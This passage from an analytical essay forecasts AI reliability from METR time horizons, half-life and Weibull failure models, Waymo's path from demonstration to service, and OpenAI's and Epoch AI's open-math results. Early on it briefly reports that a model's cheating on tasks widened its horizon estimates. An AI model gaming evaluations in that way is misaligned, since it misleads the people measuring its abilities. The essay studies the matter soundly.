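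The horizons of the strongest models are much less certain than the trend. The newer suite has 31 tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Cheating adds to the uncertainty, as the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed by ranging from 11 to more than 270 hours.

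Waiting times depend on the doubling time and hardly at all on any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times had a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

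METR published an update with much longer tasks in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Forecast dates based on time horizons therefore apply best to software tasks that a program can score. METR also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when the model had to operate a computer visually.

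### Ord's half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, supposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the compounding of steps again, with minutes as the steps. A model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks will succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. With T₅₀ for that horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

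s = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate s:

T_s = T₅₀ · log₂(1/s)

The 80% horizon is therefore 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

To turn this into a waiting time, take one task of length L and let the models improve. They reach success rate s on it when T₅₀ has grown to L/log₂(1/s). If the task takes a human ten hours, the success rate is 1% when the 50% horizon is 1.5 hours, 50% when it is ten hours, 80% when it is 31 hours, and 99% when it is 690 hours. Going from rate s₁ to rate s₂ takes

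doublings = log₂[ log₂(1/s₁) / log₂(1/s₂) ]

and this number is the same for tasks of any length. It takes 2.7 doublings to go from 1% to 50%, 1.6 from 50% to 80%, and 6.1 from 50% to 99%. At one doubling every four months, that is about 11, 7 and 24 months.

In this model, AI goes from rarely succeeding at a task to usually succeeding in about eleven months, but takes another two years to reach a 99% success rate. This is because each doubling of the horizon halves the chance of failing in each minute, which makes the new success rate the square root of the old one. Low success rates therefore rise quickly, from 1% to 10%, then to 32% and 56%. Once the rate is high, each doubling roughly halves the remaining failures, so 92% becomes 96% and then 98%.

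Starting from a rarer success adds little time. Going from a 0.01% success rate to 50% takes 3.7 doublings, only four months longer than going from 1%. The power law OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding performance has the same form and also implied large gains for very rare successes.

The conversion to months assumes that horizons at every success rate double at the same pace. Ord points out that the horizons can all grow by the same factor only if the chance of failure falls by that factor throughout the task. METR's original results supported the assumption, with doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 for the 80% horizon. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as METR cautions, its curve has only two adjustable constants, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. METR adds that better performance on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

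Ord also estimated the wait directly from METR's data. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so the 80% horizon had to double twice to match the 50% horizon. METR had reported a doubling time of seven months. At that pace, 14 months after a model could do a task half the time, a later model could do it 80% of the time. The half-life formula gives 11 months at the same pace. With a doubling time of four months, the estimate from METR's data falls to eight months and the formula's to seven.

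The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons varies with the model and the version of the estimates. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of about 55 and 20 minutes, which are 1.5 doublings apart. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's original estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, which are 2.5 doublings apart. At four months per doubling, the wait from 50% to 80% could be anywhere from six to ten months.

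### Hamilton's correction

Ord had not tested the half-life curve formally against METR's data. In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients survive or machines last. It has one more constant, the shape κ:

s = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is Ord's model. With κ below 1, the chance of failing per minute falls as the task goes on, so an AI model that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model.

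Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because κ was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, since the curve has an extra constant. He says the values for AI agents cluster around 0.6. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9.

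The effect on waiting times is simple. Solving the Weibull formula for t gives

T_s = T₅₀ · [log₂(1/s)]^(1/κ)

and the number of doublings between two success rates becomes

doublings = (1/κ) · log₂[ log₂(1/s₁) / log₂(1/s₂) ]

This is Ord's waiting time divided by κ. With κ = 0.6, going from a 1% to a 50% success rate takes 4.6 doublings, or 18 months at the faster pace, and going from 50% to 99% takes 10.2 doublings, or 41 months. With κ = 0.9, the waits are 12 and 27 months. The formula assumes that κ stays fixed while models improve. Ord notes that κ has changed little over the years and that progress has come almost entirely from the other constant, which stretches the whole curve.

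Under METR's logistic curve, if each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, then each doubling of the time horizon doubles the odds of success on any given task.

| Change in success rate | Half-life model | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, odds double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% to 50% | 3.7 doublings (15 months) | 6.2 (25 months) | 13.3 (53 months) |
| 1% to 50% | 2.7 (11 months) | 4.6 (18 months) | 6.6 (27 months) |
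| 50% to 80% | 1.6 (7 months) | 2.7 (11 months) | 2.0 (8 months) |
| 50% to 99% | 6.1 (24 months) | 10.2 (41 months) | 6.6 (27 months) |

Hamilton's correction lengthens every wait by the same factor, so the asymmetry remains. The logistic curve removes the asymmetry because odds of 1 to 99 and 99 to 1 are equally far from even on a log scale. Going from 1% to 50% success therefore takes exactly as long as going from 50% to 99%.

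The data barely distinguish the logistic curve from the Weibull. Ord reports that Hamilton found the logistic fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. The claim that AI moves from rare to usual success at a task faster than from usual to reliable success therefore depends partly on which curve is used, at least where the success rate is 1% or lower. The three curves agree much more closely on the step from 50% to 80%, which is in the range where METR has the most information.

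### Averages over different tasks

All of these curves average over different tasks of similar length, which is a bigger problem for the heuristic than the choice of formula. As with benchmark scores, a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that a model succeeds half the time on each task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and never on the rest.

METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the model's chance of success depended only on the task's length.

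Some of this unanimity comes from having only six attempts per task, since a task with a 10% pass rate will produce six failures in a row 53% of the time. The tasks that GPT-5 "never" solved may therefore include many that it would occasionally solve if given more attempts, and the ones it "always" solved may include many with a pass rate of 90%.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates two meanings of the 80% horizon. It can be the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task picked at random. The second is about an order of magnitude shorter, because a few unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones can raise it.

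Differences between tasks could even explain Hamilton's result. Suppose a model's chance of failing per minute stays constant during each task, but its half-life is one hour on half the tasks and nine hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 71% on one-hour tasks, 46% on three-hour tasks and 25% on nine-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the 71% would predict 36% on three-hour tasks and 5% on nine-hour tasks. The average falls more slowly because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the group with the nine-hour half-life. A Weibull curve fitted to these averages would have κ below 1, even though the chance of failing per minute never changes during any task.

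Ord had warned about this possibility in his original essay. Zhao proved that tasks with constant but different failure rates could alone produce any logistic curve on which doubling the task length cuts the odds of success by at most half. In one simulation where each task had a constant failure rate, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than most of Hamilton's values. Hamilton's curve may describe METR's averages well, but it can't show that AI models become less likely to fail as they work.

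The wait for a single task therefore differs from the wait for a set of tasks. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and better models reduce all the rates by the same factor, a task with a pass rate of 1% will still reach 50% after 2.7 doublings, as in Ord's original model. The average over many tasks will rise more slowly because it includes some that are far harder than most tasks of the same length. So Ord's 11 months could be right for a task on which a model has succeeded once in a hundred attempts, even if Hamilton's 18 months is right for a benchmark.

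The wait for a single task could be even shorter. Zhao used the repeated attempts in METR's data to estimate how steeply the success rate falls with length when a task's particular difficulty is held fixed. For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the median estimate in the newer data corresponds to a κ of about 1.9. If that value also describes how pass rates rise as models improve, going from 1% to 50% would take 1.4 doublings, or six months, and from 50% to 99% would take 3.2, or 13 months. Such a quick rise would fit the high rate of unanimous results, because few tasks would have intermediate pass rates when METR tests them.

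The estimate is shaky, though. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the data were compatible with a constant failure rate for all ten of these models. The method also assumes that long tasks vary in difficulty the same way short ones do.

In Zhao's experiments, an open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a chain of simple calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, which breaks the assumption that its first hour is like a one-hour task. However many attempts METR runs, success rates at different lengths can't show when during a task the model fails. METR would also need to record how far each attempt got.

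### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

The longest waits in the table are the least certain, because they depend on a part of the curve that METR can't observe. If an AI model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about ten minutes under the half-life model and 37 seconds under the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. When Ord compared Hamilton's fitted Weibull and logistic curves, the Weibull implied a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic did. That gap is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress. Ord concluded that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain.

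More attempts at the existing tasks wouldn't be enough to measure 99% horizons. METR estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contained. Diversity matters because rare failures may come from unusual kinds of task. If the suite leaves out a kind that a model would fail at in practice, the model will look more reliable than it is.

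The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them are broken, even a perfect model can't score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. A few broken tasks barely change the estimate at the 50% level. The errors in FrontierMath suggest that an error rate well below 1% would be hard to achieve.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require very short tasks, since success rates approach 99% only on those. METR says that such tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times are harder to get for them. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. That is a reasonable guess, but an 80% success rate leaves twenty times as many failures as a 99% rate, and the last failures to be eliminated may have different causes from the earlier ones.

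### Human reliability as the standard

A forecaster who wants to know when AI could take over a piece of work may not need the 99% horizon, because the people who do that work now don't succeed 99% of the time either. The professionals METR hired succeeded on only about half of the tasks that take around an hour and a half.

The wait can be much shorter if the target is the human success rate. In Ord's model, going from 50% to 99% takes 24 months at the recent pace, but reaching 90% takes 11. On a very long task where people succeed 20% of the time, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would match them after about six months.

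How people compare with AI models depends on task length, because human success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded more than 20% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time, since 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Hamilton's κ for humans was about 0.37. If a person and an AI model with a κ of 0.6 have the same 50% horizon, the model succeeds 84% of the time on tasks a tenth as long, and the person 74%. On tasks ten times as long, the model succeeds 6% of the time and the person 20%, and matching the person at that length would take about five more months of AI progress.

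Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. But METR's human curve combines people of different ability, which flattens it just as mixing easy and hard tasks does, so an individual's curve may be closer to those of AI models. The human success rates are also probably too low. People often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which is why METR left failed attempts out of its time estimates. Participants also knew less about each project than an employee would.

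Some work requires more reliability than the average person has. METR puts the success rate needed to make automation worthwhile at 98% or higher when failures are hard to detect and have serious consequences. A model and a person with equal success rates may also not be equally useful, because a colleague can often fix a bug that one engineer can't, whereas rerunning a model rarely helps when its attempts at a task nearly always have the same outcome. But where a checker can detect success and failed attempts do little harm, as in many of AISI's cyber tests, even a success rate well below the human one may be enough.

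## Self-driving cars: from a perfect drive to routine service

Driving requires far more than 99% reliability, and it is the best-known case of AI doing something perfectly once long before it could do it routinely. Before he led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto, California, in a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* quotes his account of the ride from a talk in June 2025. The car drove for about 30 minutes on highways and city streets, and nobody had to intervene. After the ride, Karpathy concluded that "self-driving is imminent".

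In the talk, he dated the ride to 2013 and said that engineers still hadn't solved the problem 12 years later. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the ride was in 2014 "or something like that". Karpathy also mentioned an earlier impressive demonstration, a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986.

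### What a faultless half hour can establish

Suppose a self-driving car makes serious mistakes at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of a half-hour drive without one is e^(−3), or about 5%. About one passenger in twenty would therefore have a perfect drive in a car too unreliable to use without a human at the wheel. The table gives the chance of such a drive for more reliable cars.

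| Average time between failures | Chance of a faultless half hour |
| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 5% |
| 43 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 95% |
| 1 year of non-stop driving | 99.994% |
| 18 years of non-stop driving | 99.9997% |

The last two rows are for human drivers. At 30 miles an hour, an average driver would have a crash that injures someone about once every year of non-stop driving, and one that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 18 years. These figures come from the benchmarks of 3.77 and 0.21 crashes per million miles that Waymo uses for the places where it operates.

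One perfect half-hour drive is decent evidence that a car doesn't fail every ten minutes. But we can't use it to tell a car that fails every ten hours from one that fails every 18 years, because both would nearly always get through half an hour without a mistake.

The pass-rate heuristic predicts only that a later system will succeed more than half the time. A car that fails every ten minutes would have to fail about a quarter as often to succeed on more than half of its half-hour drives. To match the human rate of injury crashes, it would have to fail about 50,000 times less often, and to match the rate of serious crashes, about a million times less often. The true gap is smaller, because many mistakes that make a human take over wouldn't have caused a crash, but nobody can tell from one drive how much smaller.

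Faultless drives may not have been rare by 2013. According to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of a 2026 talk by Waymo's co-chief executive, Google's project had met its first goals by around 2010. Those goals involved 100,000 miles of driving and ten routes without human intervention. If so, the heuristic's forecast for half-hour drives on suitable roads may already have come true when Karpathy took his ride. He was wrong to expect a driverless service soon, because that required a far higher success rate.

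Showing that a car is safe takes much more driving than showing that it can drive. A company's cars would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or about 950,000 half-hour drives, to establish with 95% confidence that they have fewer such crashes than human drivers. George and Dolgov (2024) report in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* that Waymo had driven more than 15 million miles without a human driver, about 15 years after the project began. Waymo had also driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, where it can turn one unusual event into thousands of variations. Dolgov cautioned that simulated people have to behave realistically, and that Waymo needs to know how often each simulated situation would occur on real roads.

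### The work left after a demonstration

Karpathy calls the path from demonstration to product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He thinks each further nine takes about the same work, and estimates that Tesla got through two or three during his five years there. Ord's half-life model implies a similar pattern, because if the time horizon doubles at a steady pace, the failure rate falls tenfold every 3.3 doublings.

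Karpathy's rule gives a reasonable date for self-driving. Going from a failure every ten minutes to the human rate of serious crashes requires about six nines, which would take 10 to 15 years at Tesla's pace. The match is partly luck, since the starting rate is assumed and Waymo's system differs from Tesla's. Still, someone who had counted nines in 2013 would have known that most of the improvement was yet to come.

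Dolgov's estimate is more pessimistic than Karpathy's. According to Summify, he said that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the work and that each nine takes ten times as much effort as the one before. If the demonstration is the first nine, it is 0.9% of the effort for three nines and less than 0.001% of the effort for six. Under Karpathy's rule, it would be a third of the effort for three nines and a sixth for six.

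The two rules are easier to reconcile if we distinguish effort from time. About a dozen people started Google's project in 2009, and Waymo raised $16 billion in a single funding round in February 2026. A company whose budget grows fast enough could spend ten times as much on each nine as on the one before without taking ten times as long. Neither man gave measurements to support his rule, so forecasters should treat both rules as rough.

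Dolgov also said the later nines are harder because they require new engineering, such as backup systems that take over when another part fails, as well as more of the work that produced the first ones. Each wave of AI since 2012 has helped Waymo, but none has been enough on its own. In 2024 he said current methods can produce a great demonstration "almost out of the box", while the really hard problems are in the "remaining 0.0001%". If demonstrations have become that easy, a perfect drive today is weaker evidence of an imminent product than it was in 2013.

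### Waymo's service and safety record

Driverless rides became routine more than a decade after Karpathy expected them. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as in 2024. By October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities, and Dolgov has put its volume at half a million trips a week. That month, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a driverless ride.

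In October 2025, Karpathy still didn't consider self-driving solved. He argued that there were few cars, that they weren't economical, and that remote staff were more involved than passengers might think. The objection about economics is still fair. In the third quarter of 2026, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, though these figures also cover other businesses.

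The safety record is much stronger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about three crashes instead of 58, regardless of who was at fault. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

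Waymo's researchers published their method in peer-reviewed papers, and outsiders can check the crash counts against reports the company must file with federal regulators. One of these papers covered 56.7 million miles, over which Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

The comparison has limits. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026, although highways had been part of Karpathy's perfect drive.

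How reliable the cars are depends on what counts as a failure. The first two rows of the table use California regulators' data for the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard (2026) analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The other two use Waymo's safety data. A dash means no comparable human figure is given.

| What counts as a failure | Waymo: average distance between failures | Human drivers |
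| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote staff help the car | 200 miles | – |
| Any collision, however minor | 167,000 miles | – |
| A crash with a reported injury | 1.5 million miles | 265,000 miles |
| A crash with a serious injury or death | 90 million miles | 4.8 million miles |

At the rate in the first row, remote staff would help on about 7% of 15-mile drives. If success means a drive without human help, Waymo's cars still succeed only about 93% of the time. The service works anyway because a car that gets stuck can usually stop and wait for help, so Waymo needs near-perfect reliability only in avoiding failures that hurt people.

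### How far the comparison carries to language models

Language models are most like self-driving cars when users bring varied requests and can't easily try again. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, bases his criticism of pass@k on such users. He argues that people who try an AI agent ten times and get one good result will call it junk. These users also often need several steps in a row to work.

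Even very good models score noticeably lower when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86%.

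The drop would have been larger if the models' failures had been spread evenly instead of concentrated in a few questions. A model that is right 97% of the time on every question would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and at least once in four tries on 97.9% of the questions. Trying again therefore hardly helped, although the model could answer at least one variant in every group.

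These results probably make models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual people without tools also answered only 91% of the original questions correctly. Nobody gave people the test of 16 answers in a row, so 86% isn't necessarily below human reliability.

The scores also suggest that language models can gain some nines faster than cars did. GPT-6 Astra scored 83% on the strict measure, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%, cutting the shortfall by more than half in one update. But this is only one pair of models, and Kelly and colleagues also cite research by Rabanser and others, who found that AI agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy on various benchmarks.

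The comparison with cars is weakest for tasks where a computer can check the result and a failed attempt does little harm. A model that writes a correct program 5% of the time can still be useful if a reliable test suite identifies the correct ones, but a car that completes 5% of its drives safely is useless because the failed drives can't be undone. Software companies can also release an imperfect product and improve it with user feedback, while Dolgov says a driverless car needs a high level of confidence from the first day.

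Patel suggested to Karpathy that language models might also have a head start, because much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have to some extent. Using them in a new field might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he thought the models still had many gaps, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and spread than anything physical.

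He was less willing to accept that errors do less harm in software than in driving. A mistake in a quick personal project may not matter, but one in a company's main product could expose the private data of millions of people. A coding model also works so fast that even a very low error rate per line could often produce serious mistakes.

In the same interview, he predicted that it would take about a decade to build AI agents that could work like an employee. Progress on some checkable tasks has since been much faster. Within months, for example, OpenAI's models went from never completing the UK's hardest cyber range to completing it in every finished run. This doesn't refute his prediction, because employees, unlike hackers, often can't keep trying until something works.

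The same job can include both kinds of task. Code that fails a test is like a Waymo car stopping to ask for help, and frequent failures may be tolerable. Faulty code is more like a crash if it passes every test and reaches customers. A forecaster who sees a model write a working program once in 20 attempts can reasonably expect work in which tests catch the mistakes to become routine soon, but should allow much longer for work in which nobody would catch them.

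## Open mathematics problems: successes counted without failures

Karpathy knew how many rides he had taken, but when a company announces that its AI has solved a famous open problem in mathematics, outsiders usually don't know how many attempts that took or how many other problems the model failed to solve. They can count successes but can't calculate a pass rate, so they can't apply the heuristic.

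The problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős show how successes can be counted without failures. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of them, and 652 remain unsolved. The project also keeps a page that tracks AI contributions, which warns that people rarely report failed attempts and that some problems listed as open already had solutions.

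Suppose 200 people each give a model a different problem, and only the four who get a proof tell anyone. The page records four successes, and a reader can't tell whether the model solves 2% of such problems or 80%. Overlooked solutions cause a different error. A model that finds an old proof or reproduces one from its training data has done a useful literature search, but that is weak evidence that a later model will solve problems that have no existing proof. Epoch AI has also warned of a milder case, in which an existing result unknown to the mathematicians who tried the problem supplies most of the solution.

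### From ten results to 372

AI companies have produced the most impressive results and have often said little about their failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, and put the total cost of finding them at about $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If that is right, and a failure cost as much as a success, all the attempts together cost about $100,000.

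A fixed set of problems makes failures visible. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had entered First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *First proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of its ten entries are likely to be correct, and withdraws an earlier claim that another was likely correct too. But people picked some of the entries from a few attempts, so even this result is closer to pass@k than to a single-attempt score.

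OpenAI's October 2026 release is more useful because it was large and the company said how many problems were attempted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI sorted 722 manuscripts into 372 groups, one for each problem, and said it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

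The model therefore made progress on 9.3% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solutions of special cases at another 27%. Counting only full solutions lowers the share from 9.3% to about 6%. A forecaster has to decide what counts as success before looking at the results, because a model that fails to prove a conjecture can often prove something about it.

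Mistakes in the proofs matter less. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Even a few dozen more withdrawals would leave the share above 8%.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, but that figure covers only the successes. If failed attempts took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every result it got. OpenAI also says that one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume that it took far more than three hours.

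The problems behind this 9% and the rumoured 2% from August may have differed greatly in difficulty, so the two figures alone can't establish that the success rate more than quadrupled in two months. The October results did come from a newer model, which OpenAI began training on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. But Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, and comparing October's 9% with that figure would suggest that the success rate had fallen sharply.

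### Why 9% of problems isn't a 9% pass rate

As with any benchmark average, very different distributions of pass rates can produce the same share of successes. The table shows three distributions that would each produce successes on about 372 of 4,000 problems, assuming one attempt per problem. In each case, a second run would again succeed on about 372 problems, but not the same ones.

| Pass rates on the 4,000 problems | Second run: repeated successes | Second run: new successes | Share solved within ten fresh attempts |
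| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.3% on every problem | 35 | 337 | 62% |
| 50% on 744 problems, zero on the rest | 186 | 186 | 19% |
| 100% on 372 problems, zero on the rest | 372 | 0 | 9.3% |

The heuristic forecasts that a later model will solve most of the 4,000 problems in the first case, but it gives no forecast for the 3,628 failures in the last case.

OpenAI could cheaply distinguish the three cases by rerunning the same model on 50 of the problems it solved. About five repeated successes would point to the first case, 25 to the second and 50 to the third. To estimate pass rates on the remaining problems, outsiders would need a list of the failures, with the number of attempts and computing time for each. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. Even if most successes took one prompt, some failed problems may have received more.

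The first case is almost certainly wrong. Leech and colleagues report that the results include 90 problems from an AI-made list of the 500 most important open problems. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the model succeeded on 18% of them, compared with 8% of the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Oddly, the model did better on the more important problems, perhaps because OpenAI put more effort into them.

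### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI has built two benchmarks of unsolved problems, partly so that failures are counted along with successes. For the first, FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians contributed problems that professionals had tried and failed to solve. Each comes with a program that can check a proposed solution, even though nobody knows one. For example, one problem is to construct a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry, which is hard to find but easy to check.

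Epoch AI gave the pilot version's 14 problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think through their ordinary web apps. The models could generally solve easier variants with known solutions, but they showed little promise on the open problems. They sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it, so some of these failures may reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of ability.

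Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the full version, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026. According to its answers to common questions, each model now gets four runs per problem, with web search, programming tools and up to a million tokens of output per run. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each run would fail all four runs about two-thirds of the time.

Failures are also ambiguous because some of the problems may have no solution. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of them, and probably less than 40%, have none. It included one problem that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, although mathematicians had no consensus on whether the conjecture was false. When the benchmark launched, a pass rate of zero on that problem could have meant either that the models were too weak or that the task was impossible.

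Epoch AI retires each problem once an AI solves it, and publishes no percentage scores for individual models. This suits a benchmark meant to find out what AI can discover, but it rules out testing the heuristic. If a model solves a problem in one of four runs, then under the heuristic its successor should usually solve it, but by then the problem has been retired.

### Repeated attempts at 68 Erdős problems

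FrontierMath Erdős, the second benchmark, keeps its problems and reports scores. Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered significant and difficult. He guessed that AI had solved only three to five problems of that standard by August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's two successful attempts cost $465 in total, but running it on all 68 problems cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

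Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. These don't count towards its score, but their results are some of the only public data on how often a model succeeds when it tries the same open problem repeatedly.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
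| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If its pass rate had been 7% on every problem, the chance of six successes in six attempts on problem 74 would have been about one in seven million. The true spread of pass rates is much closer to the last row of the earlier table. Astra apparently always solves two of the problems and rarely or never solves a large group of the others.

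Astra could still have a small chance of solving some problems in that large group. After 172 failures, its average pass rate on the 63 problems is probably below 2%. But most of the problems got between two and five attempts, and three failures on a single problem are compatible with a pass rate as high as 63% on that problem.

A larger budget may also be a reason why Astra solved five problems here and only two in the scored run. All ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, while all four successes on the other three problems cost more. Those three may therefore have required a bigger budget more than extra attempts, and Astra's pass rate on them at $300 could be close to zero. Epoch AI suggests testing the effects of budget and repetition systematically.

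The results for successive models resemble those on Zero Energy. On problem 74, four older models failed once each and Astra succeeded six times. Randomly assigning four failures and six successes would produce that split once in 210 times, so Astra is very probably better at this problem than the older models are as a group. But one attempt per model can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved it occasionally. Because the older models had no successes, the heuristic couldn't be used to predict Astra's.

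The heuristic does give a forecast for problems 548 and 571. Astra solved each once in three attempts, so a successor with the same budget should solve each most of the time. This would be a weak test of the heuristic, because one success in three attempts is compatible with any pass rate from about 1% to 91%, and Astra's pass rate may already be above one half.

The 3% score isn't comparable with OpenAI's 9%. OpenAI counted partial progress and accepted proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, whereas Epoch AI requires complete proofs in Lean, which can be much longer. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model could find a proof and still fail because it ran out of money while translating it into Lean. If later generations of models score higher, part of the gain may come from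 better translation.

### After the solutions are published

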